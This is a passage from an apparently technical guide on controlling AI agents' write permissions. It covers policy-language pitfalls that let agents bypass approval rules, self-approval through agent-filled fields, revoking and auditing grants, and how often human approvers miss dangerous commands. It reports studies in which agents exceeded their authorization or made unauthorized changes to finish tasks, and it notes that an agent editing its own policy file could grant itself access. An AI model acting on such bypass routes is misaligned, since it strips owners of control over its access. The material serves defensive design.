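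In the last two tests, even the correct rule gives the wrong answer. When the approval has no end time, conditions 1 to 7 hold, but condition 8 tries to read the missing field and Cedar skips the forbid, so the agent could use that approval forever. Checking each request against the schema would catch this, because `until` is a required field. It would also reject the request in which an agent approved, because the schema requires approvers to be users. The enforcement point has to treat a rejected request as a denial.

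The last test is worse because schema checks don't help. Cedar's validation guide notes that these checks don't confirm whether the entities a request mentions exist in the data. If the application doesn't load the record for the billing table, condition 4 can't read its owner. Cedar then skips the forbid policy, so a colleague's approval counts as if it were Jonas's.

The remedy is for the enforcement point to check the diagnostics and refuse the write if they list `agent-write-needs-approver` among the failed policies. One Cloud Please suggests a broader check, overriding an Allow whenever the diagnostics contain an error, but that brings back the problem Cedar's designers wanted to avoid, in which one broken policy stops everything. With the narrower check, both the correct rule and the faulty one pass all ten tests, though nobody should rely on the faulty one.

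### The same rule in Rego

Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine that uses a language called Rego. Rego has no built-in `forbid` rule. Several rules can share a name, and the result is true if any one of them succeeds, so a broad `allow` rule in another file would bypass a stricter one. The policy below therefore checks the ordinary permission and the approval separately and requires both. Other teams may add `permitted` rules, but only the owner of this file may define `allow`.

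```rego
package agent_writes

default allow := false

allow if {
  permitted
  approved
}

permitted if {
  input.subject.type == "agent"
  input.action.name == "write"
  input.resource.type == "table"
}

approved if {
  approval := input.context.approval
  requesters := approval.requesters
  approval.approver.type == "user"
  not approval.approver.id in requesters
  approval.approver.id == data.tables[input.resource.id].owner
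  approval.subject == input.subject
  approval.resource == input.resource
  approval.action == input.action
  time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.context.time) <
    time.parse_rfc3339_ns(approval.approved_until)
}
```

When a Rego rule reads a missing field, the result is "undefined" rather than an error, and the rule doesn't succeed. This is safe here because without an approval, `approved` is undefined, so `allow` doesn't succeed either. The `default` line then makes the answer `false`. Styra's *Rego Keyword* recommends setting a default so that the calling software never has to interpret an undefined result.

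The trap appears when the author lists reasons to refuse instead:

```rego
allow if {
  permitted
  not refused
}

refused if {
  input.context.approval.approver.id != data.tables[input.resource.id].owner
}
```

If the approver isn't the owner, `refused` is true and the agent can't write. If there is no approval, the comparison between approver and owner is undefined, so `refused` is undefined too, `not refused` is true, and the agent may write. Defaulting `refused` to `false` doesn't fix this, because `not refused` is still true when the approval is missing.

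Negation can also cause problems when a value is undefined. According to Open Policy Agent's documentation, when `not` precedes a nested function call, the engine by default evaluates the inner parts first. If one of them is undefined, the whole rule fails, even if it was meant to refuse something. An optional import, `future.keywords.not`, makes the `not` succeed instead. This repairs rules that refuse, but it can make rules that allow too permissive. For example, a check that the approver is *not* among the requesters could succeed because the list of requesters is missing. The line `requesters := approval.requesters` prevents this, because `approved` fails at that line if there is no list.

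### What agent toolkits put in the context

An otherwise correct rule fails if it reads the approval from a field that the agent fills in, and some toolkits put such fields next to trustworthy ones. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, turns each tool call into a Cedar request. The user becomes the principal, the tool's name becomes the action, the call's arguments go into `context.input`, and facts about the session go into `context.session`. Because the language model writes the arguments, an approval in `context.input` is only the agent's claim. The approval record has to go into `context.session`, where the developer's code can put it after verifying it.

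The resource in a Strands request is always the same placeholder, so `resource.owner` can't identify the billing table's owner. The developer's code would have to look up the owner and add it to the session as well.

AWS's AgentCore service works similarly. Its policies read tool parameters from the context and the contents of the user's sign-in token from tags on the principal. AWS's guide to writing policies in plain language gives "only when approval status is approved-by-manager" as an example condition. If that status is a tool parameter, the agent can approve its own request by filling it in.

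Strands also handles errors differently from plain Cedar. *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) reports from a hands-on test that the toolkit rejects a tool call whenever Cedar hits an evaluation error, whatever the settings. This prevents the missing-field problem. A separate setting controls what happens when the developer's own code fails while adding facts to the session. One option lets the call proceed, which would be a bad choice if that code fetches the approval. Jinno recommends the deny option.

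### What automated analysis can prove

An analysis tool can check a policy against every request that the schema allows, not just the requests chosen for tests. Mamat, McAdams and colleagues (2024) list this kind of analysis among Cedar's design goals. The tool translates policies into logical formulas in which the request is an unknown. A program called a solver then searches for a request that breaks a given property. If no such request exists, the property holds for every request that the schema allows.

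AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced an open-source version with a command that compares two sets of policies. A builder can use it to check that no agent ever writes without an approval. The first step is to copy the policies now in force and add one forbid to the copy:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"write",
  resource is Table
)
unless { context has approval };
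```

The second step is to compare the copy with the original. If the tool reports "Equivalent", the added forbid blocked nothing new, so the original policies already refused every write without an approval. If it reports that the copy is "Less Permissive", the original policies currently allow some of those writes. The builder can repeat the comparison with all eight conditions in the added forbid to test more than whether the field is present.

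*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes the mathematics behind such tools. It gives machine-checked proofs that five analyses neither miss violations nor report false ones. One is the equivalence check, and another checks directly that no request satisfies two sets of policies at once. On eight sample applications, the median query took under 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications. AWS runs a separate version in production, written in another language, and tests it daily against the proved one.

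The proofs assume that the solver is correct, that the policies pass validation and that the data is complete. For the billing rule, the assumptions about data and schema need the most attention. The proofs cannot cover the last test in the table, the one with the missing table record. A wrong schema can also make a proof leave out real requests. If the schema declares `approval` as required, the tool checks only requests that have one. It would then report "Equivalent" even for the faulty rule, while Cedar still allowed real requests without an approval.

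Policy analysis can't show that the `approver` field is true. The tool treats the field as a value that arrives with the request, so the result is the same whether Jonas created the record or an intruder created it in his name. The tool also can't find a route to the table that bypasses Cedar.

### AWS's coding agents

AWS publishes a sample platform for coding agents that uses Cedar to check tool calls. According to AWS's *Introduction*, a user submits a task, and an agent working unsupervised copies the repository, writes and tests the code, and opens a pull request, a proposed change for people to review.

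*Security*, AWS's security document for the platform, explains that Cedar evaluates tool calls before they run. For example, an agent that only reviews code can't edit files, and no agent can run destructive shell commands. If Cedar is unavailable, the platform denies every call. That rule doesn't cover a forbid policy that fails while Cedar is running, so a builder who copies the design should test that case too.

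A team can add policies for its own repository, and the platform's design includes approval gates driven by Cedar. The gates treat the policies loaded at the start of a task as trusted. This is reasonable only because the policies are part of the platform's deployment code, so only someone with permission to deploy can change them, and no interface allows edits while the platform runs. According to the document, the developers would have to reconsider the gates' security if a later version accepted policies through an interface.

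### Changing the rule

Deleting the forbid rule would give every agent write access to every table at once. A change to the rule can therefore be the largest privilege grant in the system, so it needs an approver like any other grant. So do edits whose effects are less obvious, such as making `approval` a required field in the schema, changing a table's owner, or removing the check on failed policies from the enforcement point.

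Jinno's test shows how quickly a policy change takes effect. A Strands agent tried to delete a record, and Cedar denied the request. The test script then added a line to the policy file and reloaded it, and the same running agent deleted the record. An agent that could write to that file could give itself new permissions, which would take effect at the next reload, so agents should not have write access to policies.

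Whoever is responsible for the authorization system should approve these changes, together with a second person who didn't write them. Jonas isn't the right approver, because he owns one table and the rule protects all of them. Agents may propose edits, as coding agents do with any other file, but they shouldn't be able to merge or deploy them. If a language model translated the policy from plain language, a feature AgentCore offers, the approvers need to read the resulting Cedar as well as the original sentence.

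The comparison tool can help them. In AWS's example, a developer splits one policy for a photo-sharing application into three that look equivalent, and the tool shows that owners can no longer view their own private photos. For the billing rule, the approvers would look for the opposite result, "More Permissive". If the schema and the data stay the same, an edit that the tool reports as equivalent or less permissive gives no agent new permissions. The company could therefore release an urgent fix of that kind after ordinary code review, but a more permissive edit should wait for both approvers.

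## Expiring, revoking and auditing approved grants

Even if Jonas considers every request carefully and the policy enforces exactly what he approved, the reporting agent can still end up with far more access than its current task needs. Each approval adds a permission, which stays in place unless someone arranges to remove it.

### Why approved grants accumulate

The number of grants in force depends on how often people approve them and how long they last. Over a long period, the average is

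grants in force = grants approved per week × average lifetime in weeks

By Little's law, the average number of grants an agent holds equals the rate at which it receives them multiplied by the average time each lasts. If an agent receives six grants a week and each lasts eight hours, or 8/168 of a week, the average is 6 × 8/168, or about 0.29, so the agent holds no grants for most of the week. If none expires, there is no steady average, and the agent holds 312 after a year.

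| Lifetime of each grant | Grants in force at six a week |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.29 on average |
| 7 days | 6 on average |
| 30 days | 26 on average |
| No expiry | 312 after one year, 624 after two |

Cutting each grant's lifetime from 30 days to eight hours reduces the total 90-fold without refusing any requests. The formula counts grants but doesn't measure how much each one allows, so it can't show whether one grant on payroll matters more than 50 on public price lists. The figure of 312 also assumes that each grant adds new permissions.

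Companies often leave agents' access in place after the work is done. In a survey for the security vendor Delinea, 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended (Help Net Security, *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 2026). 1Password found that 40% of developers give agents persistent access to systems or credentials (Help Net Security, *1Password targets standing privileges with new access management capabilities*, 2026). Both companies sell products that address the problem, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

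Excessive access usually starts with a reasonable decision. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes a team that gives a trial agent an existing key to prove its value. The trial becomes a production service, and the original key stays active. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to let them expire or to revoke them while an agent runs.

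### What each limit costs

Jonas can put several limits on a grant, including an expiry time. Each limit makes the grant safer but creates some work for whoever operates the agent.

| Limit | Billing example | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until 16:40 | The task stops if it overruns |
| Number of uses | At most 50 writes | Someone has to estimate the number, and the system has to keep one shared count |
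| Resource | Only March invoices | The database must support rules for individual rows, and related errors need new requests |
| Maximum amount | Total changes of at most €200 | The enforcement point must read each write and keep a running total |

A time limit is the easiest limit to add to a grant, but it only approximates how long the task will take. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token can remain valid after its task ends or expire in the middle of it. If it expires mid-task, the approver may get a new request that doesn't explain the original purpose. A renewal screen should therefore show why the approver first agreed and what the agent has done since. If the agent finishes early, its software should end the grant.

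A faster agent can also perform more operations before a time limit expires. Tallam reports Parakhin's proof that the number of unauthorized operations after a revocation grows with the agent's speed times the token's lifetime. A limit of *n* operations caps the number at *n*, whatever the speed. Parakhin calculates a 120-fold reduction, and Tallam concludes that time-based revocation is the wrong design for agents. But with only a count limit, an unused grant could stay valid for months, and even one permitted operation could be a database command that changes every invoice. It seems better to set both limits and end the grant at whichever comes first.

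Sub-agents and retries make it harder to count how often a grant has been used. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. A retry can cause the same problem if the first purchase went through but the reply was lost. The remedy is to reserve a use from a shared count before acting, and to keep it reserved until the outcome is known.

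Limits on resources and amounts reduce the damage a single write can do. Correcting an invoice from €1,200 to €1,020 changes it by €180, so a €200 limit allows that correction and little else. The limit has to apply to the total of all changes, or the agent could get around it by making many small ones. The system should add up the sizes of the changes regardless of sign, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out.

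### Treating "always allow" as a standing grant

When Jonas ticks "always allow", the lifetime in the accumulation formula becomes unlimited. Conditions also change while the permission stays in force. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent executed. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed, for example because a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened. An "always allow" setting is especially prone to this second problem because those facts have more time to change.

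Santos-Grueiro accepts an "always allow" setting if the system records a scope that covers the operation's full input and checks each action against that scope. A builder should store the setting as an approval record with an owner, a scope and an end date. If Jonas always allows a particular script, the record should include the script's digest, so that an edited version needs a new approval.

Some standing grants are still sensible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends them for routine tasks whose effects are minor and reversible. For sensitive systems, it recommends temporary access, with human approval where appropriate. It also proposes that agents with a reputation score above some threshold could qualify for standing permissions. As with any automatic grant, the resource's owner would have to accept that threshold in advance. Even a harmless standing grant should come up for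 renewal because people forget why it exists. For access to a public price list, that could be perhaps every 90 days.

### Time-limited access in Microsoft Entra and Google Cloud

The large cloud providers sell services that combine approval and expiry, so builders don't have to write their own. In Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM), a user who is eligible for a role must activate it before using it. Activation can require a second sign-in factor, a written reason and someone's approval. According to Microsoft, the user chooses a duration up to the administrator's maximum, and PIM removes the role when the time is up. A user with an "active" assignment can use the role without these steps. Both eligible and active assignments can be permanent or have an end date.

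AI agents, like other software, normally use applications, service principals or managed identities as their accounts. According to Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC*, administrators can't make these accounts eligible for roles on Azure resources, because the accounts can't perform the activation steps. An administrator can give an agent an active role with an end date. The role then expires, but there is no approval step when the agent needs it.

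Microsoft also lets agents gain access through access packages, which bundle group memberships, API permissions and directory roles. An agent can request a package itself, or its sponsor, the person accountable for the agent, can request one on its behalf. A package can require one to three stages of approval and set an expiry date for the access. As that date approaches, the sponsor receives a notice and can request an extension, which can trigger a new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. An administrator can also assign a package directly, so a builder should test whether direct assignment still requires approval.

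In Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager (PAM), an administrator creates an "entitlement" that lists who may request access, which roles they would get, how long they would keep them, and who approves the request. The administrator can set the maximum duration to between 30 minutes and seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*. Agents and service accounts can request grants.

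Automated systems can also approve grants if an administrator enables that setting. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* recommends automated approvers that check tickets, to avoid slow manual checks. A company that requires a human approver should leave the setting off and avoid the option that activates access without approval.

| | Entra PIM | Entra access packages | Google Cloud PAM |
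|---|---|---|---|
| Can an agent request temporary access? | Not for Azure resource roles | Yes | Yes |
| Is approval available? | Yes, as a setting for each role | Yes, in up to three stages | Yes, in up to two levels, with the second in preview |
| Maximum duration | Set by the administrator | Set in the package's policy | Up to seven days |

A request can also expire before anyone approves it. Google's service drops requests that nobody answers within 24 hours. PIM approvers also have 24 hours, and administrators can't change that limit, according to Entra Diff's *Week in brief* (2026), an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

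Both PIM and PAM can grant more than Jonas meant to approve. On Azure's access control page, administrators can create eligible assignments for a group of resources but not for a single resource. Google's entitlements apply to a project, a folder or the whole organization, and conditions can narrow them only for services that support conditions. A builder who needs write access to one table may still need a rule like the one in the previous section, with PIM or PAM handling broader administrative roles.

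Access can also continue past its stated end time, so an expiry time on the approval doesn't prove that the access has ended. Microsoft removes an expired role within seconds, but an application that relies on the role may take longer to apply the change. Google's removals take time to spread through its systems. Google also warns that PAM may not work as expected if another tool edits the access rules that PAM manages.

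### What revocation stops

Suppose Jonas withdraws his approval because the agent is changing the wrong invoices. A decision point that checks the approval record will refuse the next write, but tokens the agent already holds may keep working until they expire. Its session may also stay open. Help Net Security reports that some organizations can revoke an agent's credentials at once but need more time to end its session.

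Revoking an agent's permissions may not stop work it has already handed to other systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an operator successfully cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the agent's process exit. But the agent had already queued a message and made a reservation with an outside service, and another worker picks up the message and completes the operation.

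In the billing case, the reporting agent might have queued 400 corrections before Jonas changed his mind. To stop them, the billing database has to check the approval at the moment each change takes effect. Zhu and Wang call this check a fence. In their small simulated scenarios, which used no real outside services, canceling the task or retiring its authority only at the central ledger let a scheduled operation through. Retiring the authority and installing a fence at the destination blocked it. These tests show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often real systems have the problem.

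Santos-Grueiro tested a similar check with coding agents that fixed bugs and then published their code. In twelve runs, the researcher revoked the approval to publish to production. A service that checked only the state of the resource still published all twelve changes, while one that also checked the approval at the moment of publication published none. When the revocation came without notice, the agents in eleven of twelve runs then published to a test environment, for which they had separate approval. The instructions had named that fallback, so the result doesn't show that agents find safe alternatives by themselves. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

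Telling the agent about the revocation helps but doesn't replace the check. In a separate part of the study, five language models worked on tasks whose instructions stated the authorization rule. Without a notice, all five usually made unauthorized changes to complete the tasks, even when they could have looked up the approval's status. A timely notice prevented nearly all such changes by three of the models, but a smaller share of those by the other two.

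When an approval is revoked, sub-agents should lose the access that depended on it. They should not continue the canceled work, but shutting them down can be wrong because they may also be working for someone else under a separate approval. Each delegated permission should therefore carry the identifier of the approval behind it and expire no later than that approval. The system can then find and remove the affected permissions while the sub-agents' other work continues.

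Some services don't confirm whether they have stopped. Zhu and Wang's design reports these cases as indeterminate and never treats a timeout as success. A revocation page should do the same and show Jonas which services haven't responded.

### Lasting effects of a temporary permission

Revoking all of an agent's permissions does not undo what it did while it had access. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access to a data source blocks future reads, but copies already in the workflow need their own controls. Revocation also cannot recall data that has reached an outside recipient, such as customer addresses the agent emailed five minutes before losing access.

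An agent can use a temporary grant to create access that outlasts it. With two hours of administrator rights, it could create a key that never expires, add another agent to a group, or schedule a job that runs every night under a different account. The two-hour limit would not apply to any of these. A builder should exclude such operations from temporary grants where possible. If a task needs them, the system should give everything the agent creates the same end time as the grant, or list it for review when the grant ends.

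The owner must decide whether to keep or reverse ordinary changes to data. The agent had valid approval when it made its writes before 15:00, and some of them may be correct, so the system shouldn't reverse them automatically. Jonas needs a list of the changed invoices with their old and new values. If the agent recorded only "invoices updated", he would have to compare the table with a backup.

### When the approver leaves

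Jonas might change jobs while some of his approvals are still in force. The Cedar rule for the billing table requires the approver to be the table's current owner, so when the company transfers the table to a new owner, every write that relies on Jonas's approval fails. This protects the table but may stop an important job without warning.

By contrast, a grant that takes effect through group membership continues after Jonas leaves. The agent stays in "billing editors", and nothing prompts anyone to ask whether it should. The company can reasonably let a grant with an hour left run out. It should send the new owner a list of the standing grants and end any that the new owner hasn't confirmed by a set deadline.

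How the company should treat Jonas's past approvals also depends on why he stopped being an approver. If he moved to another department, they are as valid as when he made them. If someone stole his account, the company should suspend every approval made since the theft, even those that look ordinary. It should also suspend his approvals for the table if he never had authority over it, because even an honest mistake about ownership leaves the agent with access that no owner accepted.

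When an agent's sponsor leaves, Microsoft automatically transfers sponsorship to the sponsor's manager, so somebody remains accountable for the agent. This helps with forgotten agents, but it doesn't give the manager authority over Jonas's table. If Mara sponsors the reporting agent and leaves, her manager can ask Jonas to extend the agent's access but can't extend it directly.

### What the audit record needs

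An investigator should be able to trace a wrong invoice to a request and a decision, even six months later. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data.

| Question | What to record |
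|---|---|
| Who asked, and why? | The agent, the person whose task prompted the request, the stated reason, and the exact permission requested |
| Who approved? | The approver, the signature or sign-in behind the decision, and the resource's owner at that time |
| What did the approver see? | A copy of the screen's contents, the software version that produced it, and when the screen appeared and the approver answered |
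| What did the system grant? | The agent, action, resource and limits, the policy version, and the permissions of any group involved |
| What happened next? | Every attempted action with its time, target, result and approval identifier, anything the agent created, and any revocation |

The record needs both the requested and the granted permission because they can differ. It also needs the name of the owner at the time of approval. Otherwise, an auditor who checks the current owner would wrongly question every approval Jonas gave before he left. The identifier from the original denial connects the first three rows, as McGuinness recommends, and the approval identifier connects them to the agent's actions.

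The logs should come from the components that enforce the decision, since an agent's own account of its work may be incomplete. Santos-Grueiro's design records the decisions of the monitor and of the service that makes the change, and the target that actually changed. These records show whether an action the monitor allowed took effect.

Records also have to last until someone audits them. Google's service deletes each grant 30 days after it ends, though the audit logs last longer. A company that audits every quarter will be missing two months of grants unless it uses those logs or exports the grants before they are deleted.

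### Comparing permissions with approvals

An audit that starts from the approval records can't find a permission that nobody approved. It has to start from what agents can do now:

1. List every agent, including sub-agents and agents that run under a person's or a shared account.
2. Export their current permissions from the systems that enforce them. Include permissions gained through groups, keys, tools and saved "always allow" rules.
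3. Match each permission to an approval record, or to a rule the resource's owner accepted for automatic grants. Check the agent, action, resource, end time and approver's authority.
4. Explain every mismatch, and remove access that has no valid explanation.
5. Match logged actions to approvals that were in force at the time. This finds access that came and went between audits.

An export made with Microsoft's example command for listing roles with time limits leaves out permanent active roles. That suits the command's purpose of showing who uses PIM, but an auditor needs the permanent roles most. According to Entra Diff, a preview tool in PIM now lists permanent privileged assignments and can convert them to temporary ones.

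An audit of the reporting agent might find the following:

| Permission found | Matching record | Explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price list | An automatic rule | The list's owner accepted the rule | Keep |
| Member of "billing editors" | Jonas's approval, which ended in March | The removal job failed | Remove, and check the job's other removals |
| Write to payroll through the same group | None | A colleague later gave the group payroll access | Remove, and tell payroll's owner |
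| Use a service account's key | None | An administrator created it during an outage | Revoke, and review how the agent used it |
| Read customer records | An approval from Mara | Mara doesn't own the records | Suspend until the owner decides |

The person who investigates a mismatch shouldn't be able to fix it by backdating an approval. If the owner wants to keep the access, they can approve it from today, and the audit should still report the earlier period as unapproved. Finding the cause of each mismatch takes longer than just deleting the permission, but the same cause often affects other agents. For example, one failed removal job may have left dozens of expired permissions in place.

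Some grants, such as Jonas's two-hour approval, exist only as approval records, so the access list has no entry to compare with them. For these grants, the auditor relies on step 5 and also checks that the broad permit policy still has its accompanying forbid policy.

### Sampling approvals for quality

A permission can match its record even though Jonas should have refused it. To find such cases, someone has to read approvals and judge them. The reviewer should have authority or expertise in the same area and shouldn't have made the original decision. Before seeing the outcome, they can look at a copy of the approval screen and decide whether they would approve the request. They can then compare what the agent did with the stated purpose.

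A large company can't reread everything, but a random sample can put an upper limit on the share of faulty approvals. If that share is *p*, the probability of finding no faults in *n* random approvals is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the approvals were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher fault rate would make that chance smaller. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. For a sample with no faults, this limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so a clean sample of 60 supports only a limit of about 5%. One fault among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

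For one agent with 312 approvals a year, reading them all would be simpler. Sampling makes sense for a company with 50 such agents and 15,600 approvals a year. If just under 1% of those were faulty, the company would still have about 150 faulty approvals a year.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every fault. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the same clean sample puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 2%. A builder can test the reviewer by adding a few known bad approvals to the pile and counting how many are caught.

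A single random sample can also miss the most dangerous grants because they are rare. If 2% of approvals concern financial records, a sample of 300 contains about six of them. Finding no faults in six shows only that the fault rate for those approvals is below about 39%. The auditor should read all approvals of that kind, or sample them separately.

### Signs of a failing requirement

Totals can reveal some problems before anyone reads a sample, such as one person, Jonas, approving nearly everything. This may be legitimate if he owns most of the resources, so it helps to compare his share of approvals with the share of requests that are for resources he owns. If he approves 90% of all requests but owns only a tenth of the requested resources, the system is either sending requests to the wrong person or failing to check ownership.

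Another sign is decisions made within seconds, which become more likely when people get too many requests. The auditor can measure the time between when a request appears on the screen and when the approver answers. Jonas may need only five seconds to review a familiar request to read one table, but he would need longer for a request that lists 12 permissions. If an approver has accepted 500 requests in a row, the auditor should also check whether the requests were all sound or the approver wasn't reading them.

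When approvers grant more access than agents request, the available roles may be too broad, or approvers may be setting generous limits to avoid being asked again. For example, an agent that asks to write to one table may receive a role covering the whole database. The action log shows how much of that access the agent used. Permissions that agents never use are good candidates for removal from the role.

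Repeated renewal can make a temporary grant permanent in practice. An agent that gets eight hours of access every working morning has access throughout every working day. The owner should decide whether the agent needs permanent access under tight limits and, if so, approve it openly.

As a final check, auditors can compare the number of grants an agent holds with the average given by the accumulation formula. An agent that receives six eight-hour grants a week should hold 0.29 on average. If it holds nine at each of several randomly timed audits, either expired grants aren't being removed or the agent is gaining permissions outside the approval process.

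## Choosing how often to ask people

Jonas learns to approve without reading if the company asks him about everything, but a harmful grant can go through without his seeing it if the company asks about too little. The right number of requests depends on how much time and attention each one takes, how often people notice a bad one, and whether the company can tell in advance which ones deserve attention.

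### What a request costs and what it buys

The most visible drawback of asking people is the wait. The reporting agent's first write failed at 14:05 and Jonas approved its request at 14:40, so a one-minute correction took more than half an hour. An agent that needs three owners to agree one after another could easily lose a day.

Approvers also lose time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated agent, and those who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, 200 requests take nearly half an hour. The interruptions probably take more time than the reading, because people have to leave other work and then find their place again. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions when software reviews its actions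 than it did under the previous default.

Approvers also refuse requests they should have accepted, which delays useful work. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users frustrated by repeated false refusals may switch the check off or grant broader permissions.

Many users already work around the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe similar rules among OpenAI's own staff in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*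 (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, 80 of which involved users who had approved everything automatically.

The usual way to avoid repeated permission requests is to make the first grant broad. Jonas might give the reporting agent write access to every finance table until December so that it stops asking. He has the authority to do this and the approval is properly recorded, but the agent now has far more access than a few narrow requests would have given it. Requiring approval too often can therefore increase what agents are able to do.

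Asking a person gives the company a chance to refuse and the name of someone who accepted the risk. The person may also supply facts the agent lacks, such as that Mara has already corrected the invoice by hand. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents exceeded their authorization in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and agents that asked the user first exceeded it less often. Those agents may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

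### How often people notice a dangerous command

Researchers studied this problem on phones and in web browsers long before agents existed. Yan reviews a 2012 study of Android that found that people overlook or misunderstand permissions. Later studies found that whether people accept a request depends on its context, and that security warnings need to match how non-experts picture the danger.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Careful reviewers could produce rates this high, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if 999 in 1,000 were harmless. But high rates don't prove that users trust the agent, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company shouldn't treat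 a long run of approvals as an approver's consent to a standing permission.

To test whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which uses a language model to review actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

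Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to reconstruct all four outcomes:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own data. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

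Alex Wauters, a developer, got a much higher detection rate from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports over 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays, with a mean accuracy of 66.3%.

| Type of threat | Share that players missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
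| Lasting changes, such as a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running hostile code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players missed the command `npm run analyze` most often, at 64.7%. It runs whatever script the project's settings file defines under that name, and here the script sent data to an outside server. Most players approved it even though the game showed the script just above the prompt.

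Players also blocked harmless commands. For example, they blocked a command that set a company's internal software source 59% of the time. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Seven percent approved everything.

Wauters warns that about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in real work, and that players were under artificial time pressure. The players also knew they were looking for threats, while Anthropic's testers weren't told what the study measured. The two tests used different people and commands, so we can't tell how much these differences mattered. But people probably find more threats when they expect them and meet them often. That is a reason to send Jonas fewer requests, chosen so that more of them deserve a refusal.

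### The evidence on grants is thinner

All these results concern single actions. No published experiment appears to have measured how often resource owners notice an agent's bad requests for privileges.

The closest evidence comes from Yan, an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those that a model referred to them. The third wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

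| | Approve every action | Model chooses what to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with standing rules blocked the least, though only its difference from the first group remained significant after statistical correction. The rules themselves caused little of the problem, since only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went through were permitted by an "allow" rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when prompted.

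An "allow" rule resembles a standing grant, but participants wrote only ten, too few to show how well people judge such grants. Some of the excessive actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. The experiment does show that "ask me each time" isn't a cautious middle option if people later approve most requests. Participants in all three groups felt in control, so a company can't rely on approvers to report when their decisions get worse.

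A second clue is that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Like grants, plans come up less often than individual requests and cover more work. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attack in which an agent tries to use one approval for a different recipient. Offering a limited grant for similar requests cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver was attentive but imperfect, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one careless approval also covered later uses. The approvers were simulated, but the same mechanism applies to Jonas.

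### When asking less stops more

Suppose a company's agents make 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. That is 0.2 harmful requests a day, or 50 in a working year of 250 days. If people have to decide all 200 and notice 30% of the harmful ones, they stop

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 a day

Now suppose the company asks about only ten requests a day, chosen so that they include 90% of the harmful ones. With so few to read, people notice 80% of the harmful requests they see. They stop

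0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144 a day

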